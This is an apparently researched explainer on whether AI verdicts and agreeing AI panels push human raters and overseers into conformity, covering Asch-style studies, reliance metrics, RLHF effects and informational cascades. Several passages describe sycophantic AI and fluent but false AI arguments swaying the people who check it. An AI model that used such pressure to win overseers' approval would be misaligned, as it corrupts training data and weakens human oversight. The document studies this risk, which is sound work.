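# Do AI Systems Exert Conformity Pressure on Human Overseers and Evaluators?

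## What is conformity pressure, and why would it matter for people who oversee AI?

In social psychology, conformity means changing one's judgement or answer to match that of others. Conformity pressure is anything in a situation that pushes a person to do this, such as a unanimous group or a colleague who sounds very sure. Psychologists have long studied this pressure between people. A newer question is whether AI systems also exert it, particularly on the people whose job is to check them.

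Suppose a rater, someone whose scores help developers train or test a model, is checking whether a chatbot's sentence is accurate. She searches the web, finds a date that contradicts the sentence, and is about to mark it inaccurate. But her screen also shows that a second AI system has judged the sentence "accurate", with a paragraph of reasoning and a confidence score. She goes back to her source, wonders whether she misread it, and marks the sentence accurate.

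*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, studied raters in nearly this position. The researchers recruited people online to judge sentences from Google's Gemini models and gave some of them an AI fact-checking assistant. Within a subset of 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence, they separately analyzed the ones it got wrong. On those sentences, raters who saw the assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning were less accurate than raters who had no assistant. When raters saw only the verdict, the drop was not statistically significant. Because the experiment compared groups, it doesn't show individual raters changing their answers.

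Deferring to the AI is not always a mistake. Across all 1,918 sentences in the same study, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and unaided individual raters 75.1%, so an average rater would have scored higher by copying every verdict. But that rater would have caught none of the assistant's errors, which is the reason for having a person check. Counting how often people agree with an AI is therefore not enough to distinguish undue influence from sensible trust.

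### Where the human judgement goes

People oversee AI in three main roles. Some rate outputs, and developers train models on the ratings. Others evaluate finished models, and their scores inform decisions about whether a model is accurate or safe enough to release. A third group approves actions while a system is in use, as when a programmer accepts an AI agent's change to a codebase or a doctor signs off a suggested dose. A bad approval in this third role does its damage immediately, and no later step averages it with other judgements.

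In training, a shifted judgement can travel a long way. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2017. For a chatbot it runs roughly like this. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect a large number of such choices and use them to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The usual formula links scores to choices:

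P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means raters pick A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the chatbot (the "policy") to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. No person looks at most of the answers the chatbot produces at this stage. The reward model scores them in place of the raters, based only on the raters' recorded choices.

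Pressure that pushes raters in the same direction biases their scores towards one kind of answer, whereas random mistakes only add noise. Suppose raters left alone would split evenly between two styles of answer, but something on their screens shifts the split to 60:40. The reward model will learn a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, between the styles, and training will move the chatbot towards the favoured one as if raters had actually preferred it.

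Using AI raters does not remove the problem because, as Jain and colleagues point out, developers still use human input to train them and human judgements to evaluate them.

### Asch's lines

The classic evidence that people change an easy judgement to match a group comes from Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine young men sit in a classroom, look at a line on a card, and take turns saying aloud which of three other lines has the same length. All but one are confederates, who have agreed to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The real subject hears nearly all of their answers before his turn. The task is easy because the wrong lines differ from the correct length by three quarters of an inch to an inch and three quarters.

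In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), 123 students erred in the majority's direction on 36.8% of those 12 rounds, while a control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, erred 0.7% of the time. Among the 123, the rate ranged from 33.4% to 43.0% across three colleges, a spread small enough to be chance. A lower figure of 32% also circulates, which comes from *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (Asch, 1951), where 68% of the answers were correct. Textbooks sometimes confuse the two studies. *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, attributes the 32% to the 123 students.

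Subjects varied widely around the average. About a quarter never yielded, while 27% went with the majority on eight or more of the 12 rounds. Most answers were right, which Asch stressed but retellings tend to omit.

Two of his variations bear directly on AI. In one, he changed the number of confederates who contradicted the subject. Subjects erred on only 3.6% of rounds against one confederate, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and adding more made little further difference. In the other, one person disagreed with the majority. When that person answered truthfully, subjects erred only a quarter as often, and when he chose a line further from the truth than the majority's, errors still fell to 9%.

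*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) replicated the result at the University of Bern. In the line task, with five confederates and 202 valid subjects, subjects erred on 33% of the rounds where the group was wrong. When they were paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the figure fell to 25%. The study also asked five political questions, and the share of people who said yes differed by an average of 38 percentage points depending on whether the confederates had said yes or no. For example, 29% wanted more power for trade unions after the group said no, compared with 72% after the group said yes.

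Many raters work for money, and the effect of payment on conformity is less settled than the Bern result suggests. Franzen and Mader review an earlier experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, in which 90 participants did an eyewitness task. A cash prize roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but a person who badly wants to be right and cannot tell what is right has good reason to copy others, and judging the output of a capable AI is often hard.

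### Two reasons to go along

Asch's subjects gave different reasons for yielding. Some had decided "I am wrong, they are right." Others did not want to spoil his results, or took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect they had to hide. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard turned this into the distinction the field still uses, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is influence to accept what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is influence to meet another's expectations, whether to gain approval or to escape ridicule.

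To separate the two, they varied Asch's experiment with 101 students at New York University. Some subjects sat face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed the answers of three other students. One partitioned group was told that the five most accurate groups of twenty would win theatre tickets, which gave its members a reason to care about one another. In other versions, subjects wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's. Each subject faced 24 rounds in which the majority answered wrongly.

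| Condition | Mean errors towards the majority, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, competing as a group for a prize | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer written first on a pad and then erased | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer written first on a signed sheet | 1.38 |

These groups are small, with 11 to 15 people each, but group membership more than doubled the errors, and nearly half the people in the prize condition mentioned feeling obligated to the others. Both results reflect normative influence. Anonymous subjects, who had no disapproval to fear, still erred on about a quarter of the rounds. Deutsch and Gerard interpreted these remaining errors as informational influence, meaning that people took the lights as evidence. Subjects also erred more when they judged the lines from memory, which fits the idea that people rely on others most when they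 are unsure.

Conformity can take the form of compliance, which is going along outwardly while privately disagreeing, or conversion, which is coming to believe the new answer. According to OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally changes a person's private opinion, whereas people who conform only to fit in may keep their old view. Researchers try to distinguish compliance from conversion by comparing public answers with private ones. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* explains that this comparison is imprecise, because most experiments put different people in the public and private conditions, and because answering privately while everyone else answers aloud may itself change how a subject behaves.

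A rater who complied and a rater who was converted look the same in training data, but they need different remedies. Privacy may free someone who is merely going along, though it does little for someone who now believes the sentence is true.

### Can a machine exert social pressure?

Deutsch and Gerard wrote that if a measuring instrument that had always seemed infallible contradicted a person's eyes, the person might well change their mind, but one could hardly call the influence normative. On that view, an AI verdict can mislead people, as a gauge reading can, but they don't go along with it to avoid disapproval.

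Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford disputed the last part, reporting in *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) that even people experienced with computers apply social rules when evaluating one. The best-known demonstration, described in an account from the laboratory in *Communications of the ACM*, concerns politeness. A computer taught participants some material, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about its performance, either on that computer, on another one across the room, or on paper. Those who answered on the computer they were rating gave it higher marks, much as people soften their judgment of someone who asks for it directly, but they firmly denied being polite.

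If that holds for today's AI, a rater might be lenient with a chatbot for reasons unrelated to evidence. But Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, did not find the effect when she repeated the text-based version with 132 people. The original comparison had ten per condition. In the 1990s, the scores were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one, while Heyselaar got 5.7 for both. She suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, though she acknowledges that participants may have assumed the two machines shared data and been polite to both.

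Researchers disagree about what this means for chatbots. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, hold that the core of the thesis still stands. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* uses Heyselaar's point to predict, rather than show, that the effect will appear with chatbots because they are still emerging. However, *One size fits all?* found that people treated robots less considerately than they treat other people. The early experiments also used fixed-rule machines in single sessions, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) observes, so they could not capture the effects of a system that adapts to its user over months. The thesis gives good reason to look for normative pressure from AI, but it is not evidence that such pressure exists.

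### The signals an AI gives off

In Asch's experiments, disagreement from just one person barely changed subjects' answers. If an AI counted as one more peer, and the task were as plain as matching lines, its wrong verdict should have almost no effect on a human overseer. Any larger effect has to come from the difficulty of the task or from how the AI presents itself.

Agreement among several AIs is the closest parallel to the majority in Asch's experiments. How strong that agreement is as evidence depends on whether the systems make mistakes independently. Three copies of one model may share a mistake, and then their agreement is little better evidence than a single opinion. A rater who sees three matching verdicts may not discount them for this.

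Agreeing with people has the opposite effect, because it gives them less reason to reconsider. Asch's subjects felt warmly towards the partner who agreed with them and credited him with giving them confidence. A sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell people what they already believe, would be such a partner for someone who is wrong.

Confidence is a cue to how reliable an answer is. Deutsch and Gerard proposed, without data of their own, that people discount the judgement of others who seem unsure. An AI that words its guesses and certainties the same way removes that cue. Its explanations can be real evidence, and a rater who changes her mind because of a sound argument has done her job. But a fluent argument for a false conclusion can mislead her if she has no quick way to test it.

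If an AI exerts normative pressure, it most likely does so through its human-like presentation. Modern chatbots have most of the features that the Stanford group expected to trigger social responses. These features, listed in Communications of the ACM, include language, voice, displays of emotion, attention to the user, and roles that people traditionally fill, such as teacher.

Authority differs from all of these because it involves obedience rather than agreement. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, 65% of participants in the first version followed an experimenter's orders all the way up to what they believed was a 450-volt shock. An AI rarely gives its overseer orders, but the overseer may still see it as an expert. People sometimes follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence in front of them, a tendency known as automation bias.

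## How can undue conformity be told apart from sensible trust?

A rater and an AI can give the same answer without either having influenced the other. If the rater is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 88%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree 69% of the time without seeing each other's work. A higher rate suggests influence, but the rater could have either learned from a good assistant or stopped thinking.

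Many studies report how often people agree with an AI, even though this doesn't show whether the AI was right when they agreed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Eight of them reported an "agreement fraction", the share of final answers that match the AI's. Asking people how much they trust the system doesn't solve the problem, because someone can distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

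### First answer, advice, final answer

To measure influence, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have answered without the AI. The usual solution is the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced to study how people use advice (*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*). The "judge" answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. In one task from *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants read a defendant's profile, predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, and rated their confidence. They then read an AI's prediction with a short explanation and made a final prediction. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants gave a first answer in this way.

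When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A rater who first gives an essay 40 points, sees that the AI gave it 60, and settles on 45 has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's score, so her weight on the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The typical average in judge-advisor studies is about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. That is below 0.5, the best weight when the two estimates are equally good and independent. The average can also hide how individuals responded, since 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way or that three people in ten adopted the advice and seven ignored it.

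For yes-or-no answers there is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It still mixes good switches with bad ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separated them with two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

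RAIR = wrong first answers changed to match a right AI / all wrong first answers that met a right AI

RSR = right first answers kept against a wrong AI / all right first answers that met a wrong AI

Both ratios leave out cases where the first answer already matched the AI's, because nothing there shows whom the person relied on.

In a hypothetical example, a rater checks 100 sentences with an AI's help. Her initial answers are right for 75 sentences, and the AI's are right for 88.

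| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 66 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (switched) | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept) | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (kept) | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |

She and the AI disagreed at first on 31 sentences, and she switched on 22 of them, a switch fraction of 71%. Her RAIR is 16/22, or 73%, and her RSR is 3/9, or 33%. The AI has helped her, since she ends with 85 right answers instead of 75. But she now contradicts only three of the AI's 12 mistakes, when on her own she would have contradicted nine.

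The two ratios have to be read together. Someone who switches at random in 70% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 70% and an RSR of about 30%, which sum to 100%. Only a sum above 100% shows that a person can tell good advice from bad, and the invented rater, at 106%, barely can. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, so they switched in 29.6% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong. They mostly kept their own answer in both cases, which suggests that the high RSR reflects stubbornness rather than, as the researchers took it, an ability to recognise wrong advice.

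A score that combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong is easy to misread. If the AI is usually right, people who follow it more often will score better overall, even if they are no better at judging its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. It cautions against concluding that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because there was no measurable difference between how explanations affected the rate at which people followed right advice and the rate at which they followed wrong advice.

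The design has its own weakness. Giving a first answer may make people less willing to change it, as it did with Deutsch and Gerard's subjects when they wrote theirs on a signed sheet. An AI verdict that is already on the screen when a rater starts work could therefore have more influence than a judge-advisor experiment would suggest. The evidence on this is mixed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which Fogliato and colleagues showed some people an AI's prediction at once and others only after they had given a first answer. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups.

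### When switching is the right choice

The invented rater changed her ratings of six sentences that she had first rated correctly. Whether that was a fault depends on what a sensible person would have done with the information she had.

Suppose that "accurate" and "inaccurate" are equally likely before anyone looks, that rater and AI are each as good at recognising one as the other, and that their errors are independent. Call the rater's accuracy h and the AI's accuracy a. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and Bayes' rule gives

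P(AI is right, given disagreement) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

With h = 0.75 and a = 0.88, the numerator is 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22 and the other term is 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.09. These correspond to the 22 and 9 disagreements in the table. The probability that the AI is right when the two disagree is therefore 0.22/0.31, or about 71%. A rater who knows nothing else should switch every time, which would give her an RSR of zero and 88 right answers out of 100.

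These accuracies are close to what Jain and colleagues measured across their whole set of sentences. But on the 280 sentences where their AI had low confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided human ratings. If we round these to 60% and 70%, the formula gives 0.18/0.46, or about a 39% chance that the AI is right when it and the rater disagree. A rater who switches on these items is probably replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and if she switches every time, her accuracy will fall from 70% to 60%.

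Her knowledge of the particular sentence also matters. If she has found a reliable source and is 95% sure, the chance that an 88% accurate AI is right when it disagrees with her drops to 28%. The rater in the opening example was probably in this position, since she had a contradicting date in front of her.

Real errors are rarely independent, because some sentences are hard for both people and AI. This changes the 71% but can't push it below half, because on yes-or-no questions the party that is more accurate overall is also right in most disagreements. Shared errors do make agreement less reliable. If errors are independent, an answer that both parties give is right 96% of the time. If both were wrong on seven sentences in a hundred instead of three, that would fall to 91%.

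*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the AI turns out to have been right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. The paper argues for the second standard with the example of someone who is right 60% of the time, is unsure of an answer, and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Even if the AI happens to be wrong in this case, it seems odd to call the person's reliance inappropriate. RSR and RAIR are outcome-graded, so a low RSR does not prove undue influence. But the strategy-graded standard requires an estimate of the AI's accuracy on similar items, and someone evaluating a new model often has no track record to base one on, because her job is to produce that record.

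Guo and colleagues made the strategic standard measurable by comparing people with an ideal Bayesian decision-maker who sees the same items, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer. They divide the gap between the two into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong items. They applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that people relied too much on an AI's help when answering law-school admission questions. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so simply telling people to trust it less would have helped little. The benchmark favors the ideal decision-maker because it treats the experiment's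 own data as the true odds, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

### Why sensible deference can still spoil oversight

A rater who switches to the 88% accurate AI's answer whenever they disagree gets the best score she can. But her ratings are then copies of the AI's and add no information.

The loss is easiest to see with several raters. Suppose three people, each right 75% of the time, judge every sentence separately and make independent errors. All three will contradict the AI on 42% of its mistakes, but on only 1.6% of its correct verdicts. A developer who follows the AI except when all three object will be right about 92% of the time. If all three defer to the AI, each rater's accuracy rises from 75% to 88%, but the developer's accuracy is also only 88%, and every error the AI made is recorded as unanimously approved by the raters.

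Pooling real raters' verdicts improves accuracy less than this arithmetic implies. When Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict of unaided raters, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. Five independent raters of that quality would reach about 90%, so presumably some sentences misled many raters. Even this smaller gain depends on the raters not having copied from a common source.

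The same problem arises when raters can see each other's verdicts. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose but not why. If we apply this to raters, the first follows her own judgement. The second does the same if his judgement matches her verdict, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the evidence is then balanced. If the first two verdicts are both "accurate", the third rater should say "accurate" even if her own research suggests otherwise, since the earlier verdicts outweigh it. The fourth rater knows that the third's verdict carries no information, so he is in the same position and does the same. In this informational cascade, each rater has good reason to ignore their own evidence, so their verdict gives the next rater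 no new information.

Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. If each rater alone is right 75% of the time, the model's formula gives a 19% chance that a sequence of raters ends in a wrong cascade, however long the sequence is. A thousand raters in sequence therefore do only slightly better than one rater working alone, who is wrong 25% of the time.

In a model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else copies that person, and the cascade begins with the second verdict. The model is about people, but it would also apply to an AI verdict at the top of a rater's screen if the AI is known to be more accurate than the raters. Fifty human approvals below that verdict may reflect only the AI's judgement. People later in the line do better when the first person is slightly less accurate than they are, because the second person then has a reason to think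 independently. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be best for the least accurate to decide first, which here would mean collecting the human ratings before anyone sees the AI's.

### Signs of normative pressure

People in a cascade follow others because of the evidence their choices provide, not to gain approval. Everything described so far could also happen if the AI were replaced by a thermometer, so to show normative influence, researchers have to find an effect that evidence alone can't explain.

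One sign of undue conformity would be a gap between public and private answers. If raters agree with an AI when it can respond to their answers, but not when nobody will see them, they are complying without having changed their minds. The pressure may come from an employer rather than the AI, since a paid rater could expect her disagreements with the AI to be counted as mistakes. An experiment therefore has to vary separately whether the AI responds and whether a supervisor sees the answers.

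A second sign would be that people who feel more pressure also switch more. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this in nine groups of 26 to 32 people, each doing one of three prediction tasks with one, three or five AIs. After 50 trials, participants rated the pressure they had felt from the AI on a scale from 0 to 6. Group averages were low, between 1.1 and 1.6. Felt pressure correlated significantly with switching in one group, which had predicted reoffending with five AIs (r = 0.42). This is weak evidence, because nine tests have a roughly 37% chance of producing at least one false positive. Participants also rated whether the AI seemed more intelligent than they were, and that rating correlated with switching in two groups, which fits informational influence better. Some comments described social pressure, such as "I felt I had to go along" when the AIs formed a majority. But people gave these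 ratings and comments after the task, and those who had switched often might have reported pressure to explain it.

Experimenters can also change a social cue that carries no information. They give the AI a name, a face or a warmer tone, keep its verdicts and accuracy the same, and see whether people switch their answers more often. Tsuchiya and Baba did this with panels of three AIs and found no increase in conformity pressure on average. Even an increase would not be enough to show undue conformity, because people may take a human-like manner as a sign of competence and so treat the cue as evidence. Telling participants that the AI's verdicts are random would rule that out, provided they believe it. Some might still move towards an answer merely because they had just read it, so a comparison group would need to see the same random verdicts as plain text, without the human-like features.

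## Do people go along with a group of AI agents that agree?

In 2014, Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues tested whether machines can exert group pressure by replacing Asch's confederates with robots. Their participants did not go along with the robots. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues got the same result with adults in 2018, but children did conform. Also in 2018, Nicole Salomons and colleagues found that people did follow the robots in a task that used evocative pictures and had no plainly right answer.

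*Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) reviews the experiments by Brandstetter, Salomons and others, and links their mixed results to the task. People tend not to follow a machine when the right answer is clear, but do so more often when they are unsure. Asch's subjects yielded to other people on about a third of the rounds even though they could see which line was right. Adults mostly don't yield to robots in that situation, which suggests that disagreeing with a group of robots is not very uncomfortable.

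In their own experiments, Riva and colleagues compared the influence of one AI adviser with that of one human adviser. In the first, 156 people looked at images of 138 to 288 white dots for seven seconds and guessed the number. They then saw the images again, along with two estimates that supposedly came from an AI and another person. Each time, one estimate was 15% too high and the other 15% too low. People's new guesses were on average 26% away from the AI's estimate and 31% away from the human's, a small but significant difference. Although the two advisers were equally accurate, 121 of the 156 participants said the AI was more accurate.

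Participants then guessed a third time with no advice on the screen. Those who had seen the AI overestimate guessed 35 dots higher than they had originally, compared with 16 dots higher for those who had seen it underestimate. Because the advice was no longer shown, this difference looks more like a change of belief than outward compliance.

In the second experiment, 102 people chose between two descriptions of an ambiguous picture, one supposedly from an AI and one from a person. This time they leaned towards the human, by about a quarter of a point on an 11-point scale. People seem to follow whichever source they expect to be good at the task, which is how informational influence should work.

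### Several agents with one opinion

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), just over 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. To isolate the effect of the number of agents, every participant got the same set of arguments, either all from one agent or from several taking turns.

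When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one, perhaps because so much opposition made some people hold more firmly to their own views. The advantage of three agents over one appeared when the topic was video games but not when it was self-driving cars.

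People did feel more pressure to agree when there were more agents. Song and colleagues measured normative influence on a seven-point scale, with items such as "I felt that I had to agree with the opinion of the agent(s)". Across the two topics, ratings averaged about 3.8 with five agents and 3.0 with one. Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly. In answer to an open question, six of the 30 people with five agents reported pressure to agree, and one of them compared the agents to a "high school clique". One of the 31 people with a single agent reported pressure to agree.

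Part of this pressure may have come from the set-up. A separate host agent ran the conversation, and two participants said they felt like the odd one out because it remarked that the other agents all agreed. Participants in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than those in the other two groups, and within the five-agent group, younger people tended to report more pressure.

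People also shift their answers towards those of machines that give no arguments. *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) describes a 2022 quiz in which 72 students at Heidelberg University answered 23 general-knowledge questions and six questions about economic policy on their own, then answered them again after seeing three bots' answers. The instructions identified them as bots, although each had a nickname and an AI-generated face.

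On the factual questions, the average conformity score was 63.4%. A student's score is the share of possible switches towards the bots' answer that the student made, minus the share of possible switches away from it. On the policy questions, students moved 22.9% of the way to the bots' position. The bots were never more than two steps away on a five-step scale, so students moved less than half a step.

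The 63.4% and Asch's 36.8% measure different things, because Asch counted only rounds on which the majority was wrong, while *Social Conformity to Bots* does not report how many of the bots' answers were wrong. The students were paid mainly for correct answers in the second round, had only ten seconds per question, and followed the bots more if they had scored badly alone. It is reasonable for someone who has no idea of the answer to copy three bots that agree.

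The shift on policy is harder to explain this way, because there is no correct answer to copy. Students may have felt uncomfortable being the only one to disagree, but they could also have taken the bots' agreement as a sign of expertise. They also may not have kept in mind that they were dealing with machines. When they later described "the others" in the game, 90% did not refer to them as bots.

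*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared discussions of facts and values in group chats between one person and three agents built on GPT-4o. Each of the 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, discussed one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one value statement, for example about whether customers must always tip. Participants marked their view on a scale from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

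Some participants faced three agents who opposed them throughout. Others faced one opponent and two supporters. For the rest, the chat began with one opponent, and the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds. The coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model give these average movements over the four rounds:

| Agents opposing the participant | Facts: movement in either direction | Facts: net movement towards the opposing side | Values: movement in either direction |
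|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 31 points | 12 points | 11 points |
| One throughout | 24 points | 13 points | 11 points |
| One, then two, then three | 18 points | 3 points | 11 points |

On factual questions, people's views shifted most under unanimous opposition, and Lee and Lee stress this result. But the net movement towards the opposing side was about the same with one opponent as with three, and the differences in net movement between the groups were not statistically reliable. Three opponents apparently made people's views shift more without persuading more of them. Some participants found the agreement suspicious, and one said it "looked coordinated or scripted".

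Moving towards the agents could bring participants closer to the truth, because the agents opposed whatever the participant believed. For example, participants who began by thinking that koalas are bears heard the agents argue, correctly, that they are not.

### Panels that agree and panels that split

Tsuchiya and Baba put participants in a position closer to a rater's, with tasks that had correct answers and a first answer given before any advice was shown. Their first study varied the number of AIs and included 260 of their 348 online workers. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. On their own, people were right 64% of the time.

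The advisers were simple statistical models called decision trees, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o turned each tree's reasons into a short explanation. Participants saw advice from one, three or five of these AIs, one after another. With three or five AIs, Tsuchiya and Baba counted a switch whenever someone changed their answer to the majority's.

Adding AIs did not make people switch significantly more often. Three AIs improved final accuracy compared with one on the income task (from 70.6% to 73.7%) and the dating task (from 64% to 68%), but not significantly on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

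Agreement within the panel mattered much more than the panel's size. The table shows the results for panels of three. RAIR is the rate at which people switched to a correct majority, and RSR is the rate at which they held out against a wrong one.

| Task | Panel of three | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Split 2–1 | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
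| Reoffending | Split 2–1 | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Split 2–1 | 37% | 65% |

On the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs contradicted them, compared with 60% when one AI agreed with them. On each of the other two tasks, the gap was 33 percentage points in the same direction.

The two ratios add up to between 91% and 111% in every row, close to the 100% expected from random switching, so people could barely tell right advice from wrong, whether the panel agreed or not. Unanimity mainly made them more willing to switch, which did not lower their accuracy. On the income task, people who initially disagreed with the majority ended up right 57% of the time with a unanimous panel and 51% with a split one. The differences on the other tasks also favoured unanimous panels, but they were small enough to be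 due to chance.

One weakness of the comparison is that unanimous and split panels judged different cases, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign whether the trees agreed. A profile that all three trees get wrong probably misleads people too. Someone who got it right may have been guessing, and would give up that answer easily. Unanimous panels also gave three explanations for the same verdict, while split panels gave two for one verdict and one for the other. Some of the gap between 21% and 60% may therefore come from the cases and explanations rather than the agreement. Separating these effects would require showing different people the same case with the same explanations and varying only how many AIs appear to agree.

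Asch's subjects erred only a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Panels of five show what a single dissenting AI does against a majority of four:

| Task | Measure | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Switched to the majority | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Income | RSR | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Reoffending | Switched to the majority | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Reoffending | RSR | 58% | 50% | 84% |
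| Dating | Switched to the majority | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| Dating | RSR | 44% | 62% | 67% |

One dissenting AI made people switch significantly less often on the reoffending and dating tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenting voice relieves the pressure to conform, but they did not show that it helps people resist a wrong majority. RSR did not differ significantly between 5–0 and 4–1 panels on any task, and on reoffending it was lower with the dissenter. On that task, the dissenter also made people reject good advice. RAIR fell from 68% to 35%, and after an initial disagreement people ended up right 37% of the time instead of 67%. These estimates are rough, since each group had about 30 people and few of their 50 cases involved a unanimous panel that was wrong. Still, a dissenting AI seems to make people more cautious about the majority, even when the majority is right.

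For a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 88 more people and gave the three AIs photographs of faces, names and a conversational tone. A separate check confirmed that people found these advisers more human-like. Switching hardly changed. The rates were 63% with human-like panels and 64% with plain ones on income, 41% and 40% on reoffending, and 52% and 45% on dating. RSR did not differ significantly either. But with about 30 people in each group, the study would probably have missed any difference in switching smaller than about 18 percentage points. On the income task, people with human-like advisers felt more in charge of their decisions than people with plain ones.

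### Evidence or pressure?

People who conform to AI panels in these experiments may be treating agreement as evidence, or they may dislike being the odd one out. On questions with a correct answer, most of the findings suggest the first explanation. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants reported little pressure. Reported pressure correlated significantly with more switching in only one of the nine groups in the first study and one of the three groups with human-like panels (r = 0.42, on income). Twelve tests would produce two or more significant correlations by chance about 12% of the time. One participant explained that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it."

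Lee and Lee asked participants separately about compliance (answering against one's true belief because of social pressure) and conversion (actually changing one's mind). The average rating was 2.2 for compliance and 4.6 for conversion, and neither depended on how many agents had opposed the participant. These ratings can't rule out social pressure, because people may not recognise it or admit to it, but they match how participants behaved. The number of opponents affected how far participants moved on questions of fact but not on questions of values, where a wish to fit in should have shown most clearly.

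Song and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Larger groups exerted more normative influence but no more informational influence. The different task may explain this. Their participants discussed social issues, and five agents working through the same list of arguments are no better informed than one. If participants realised this, extra agents could affect them only socially. The shift on economic policy in the Heidelberg quiz may be another sign of normative influence, though a small one.

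For someone who checks facts, informational influence is therefore the better-supported risk. A rater who scores answers for tone, fairness or political balance has a task closer to that of Song and colleagues' participants, and may also feel some normative pressure. None of these studies of AI groups varied whether the agents could see a person's answer, which would be the most direct way to separate informational influence from normative pressure.

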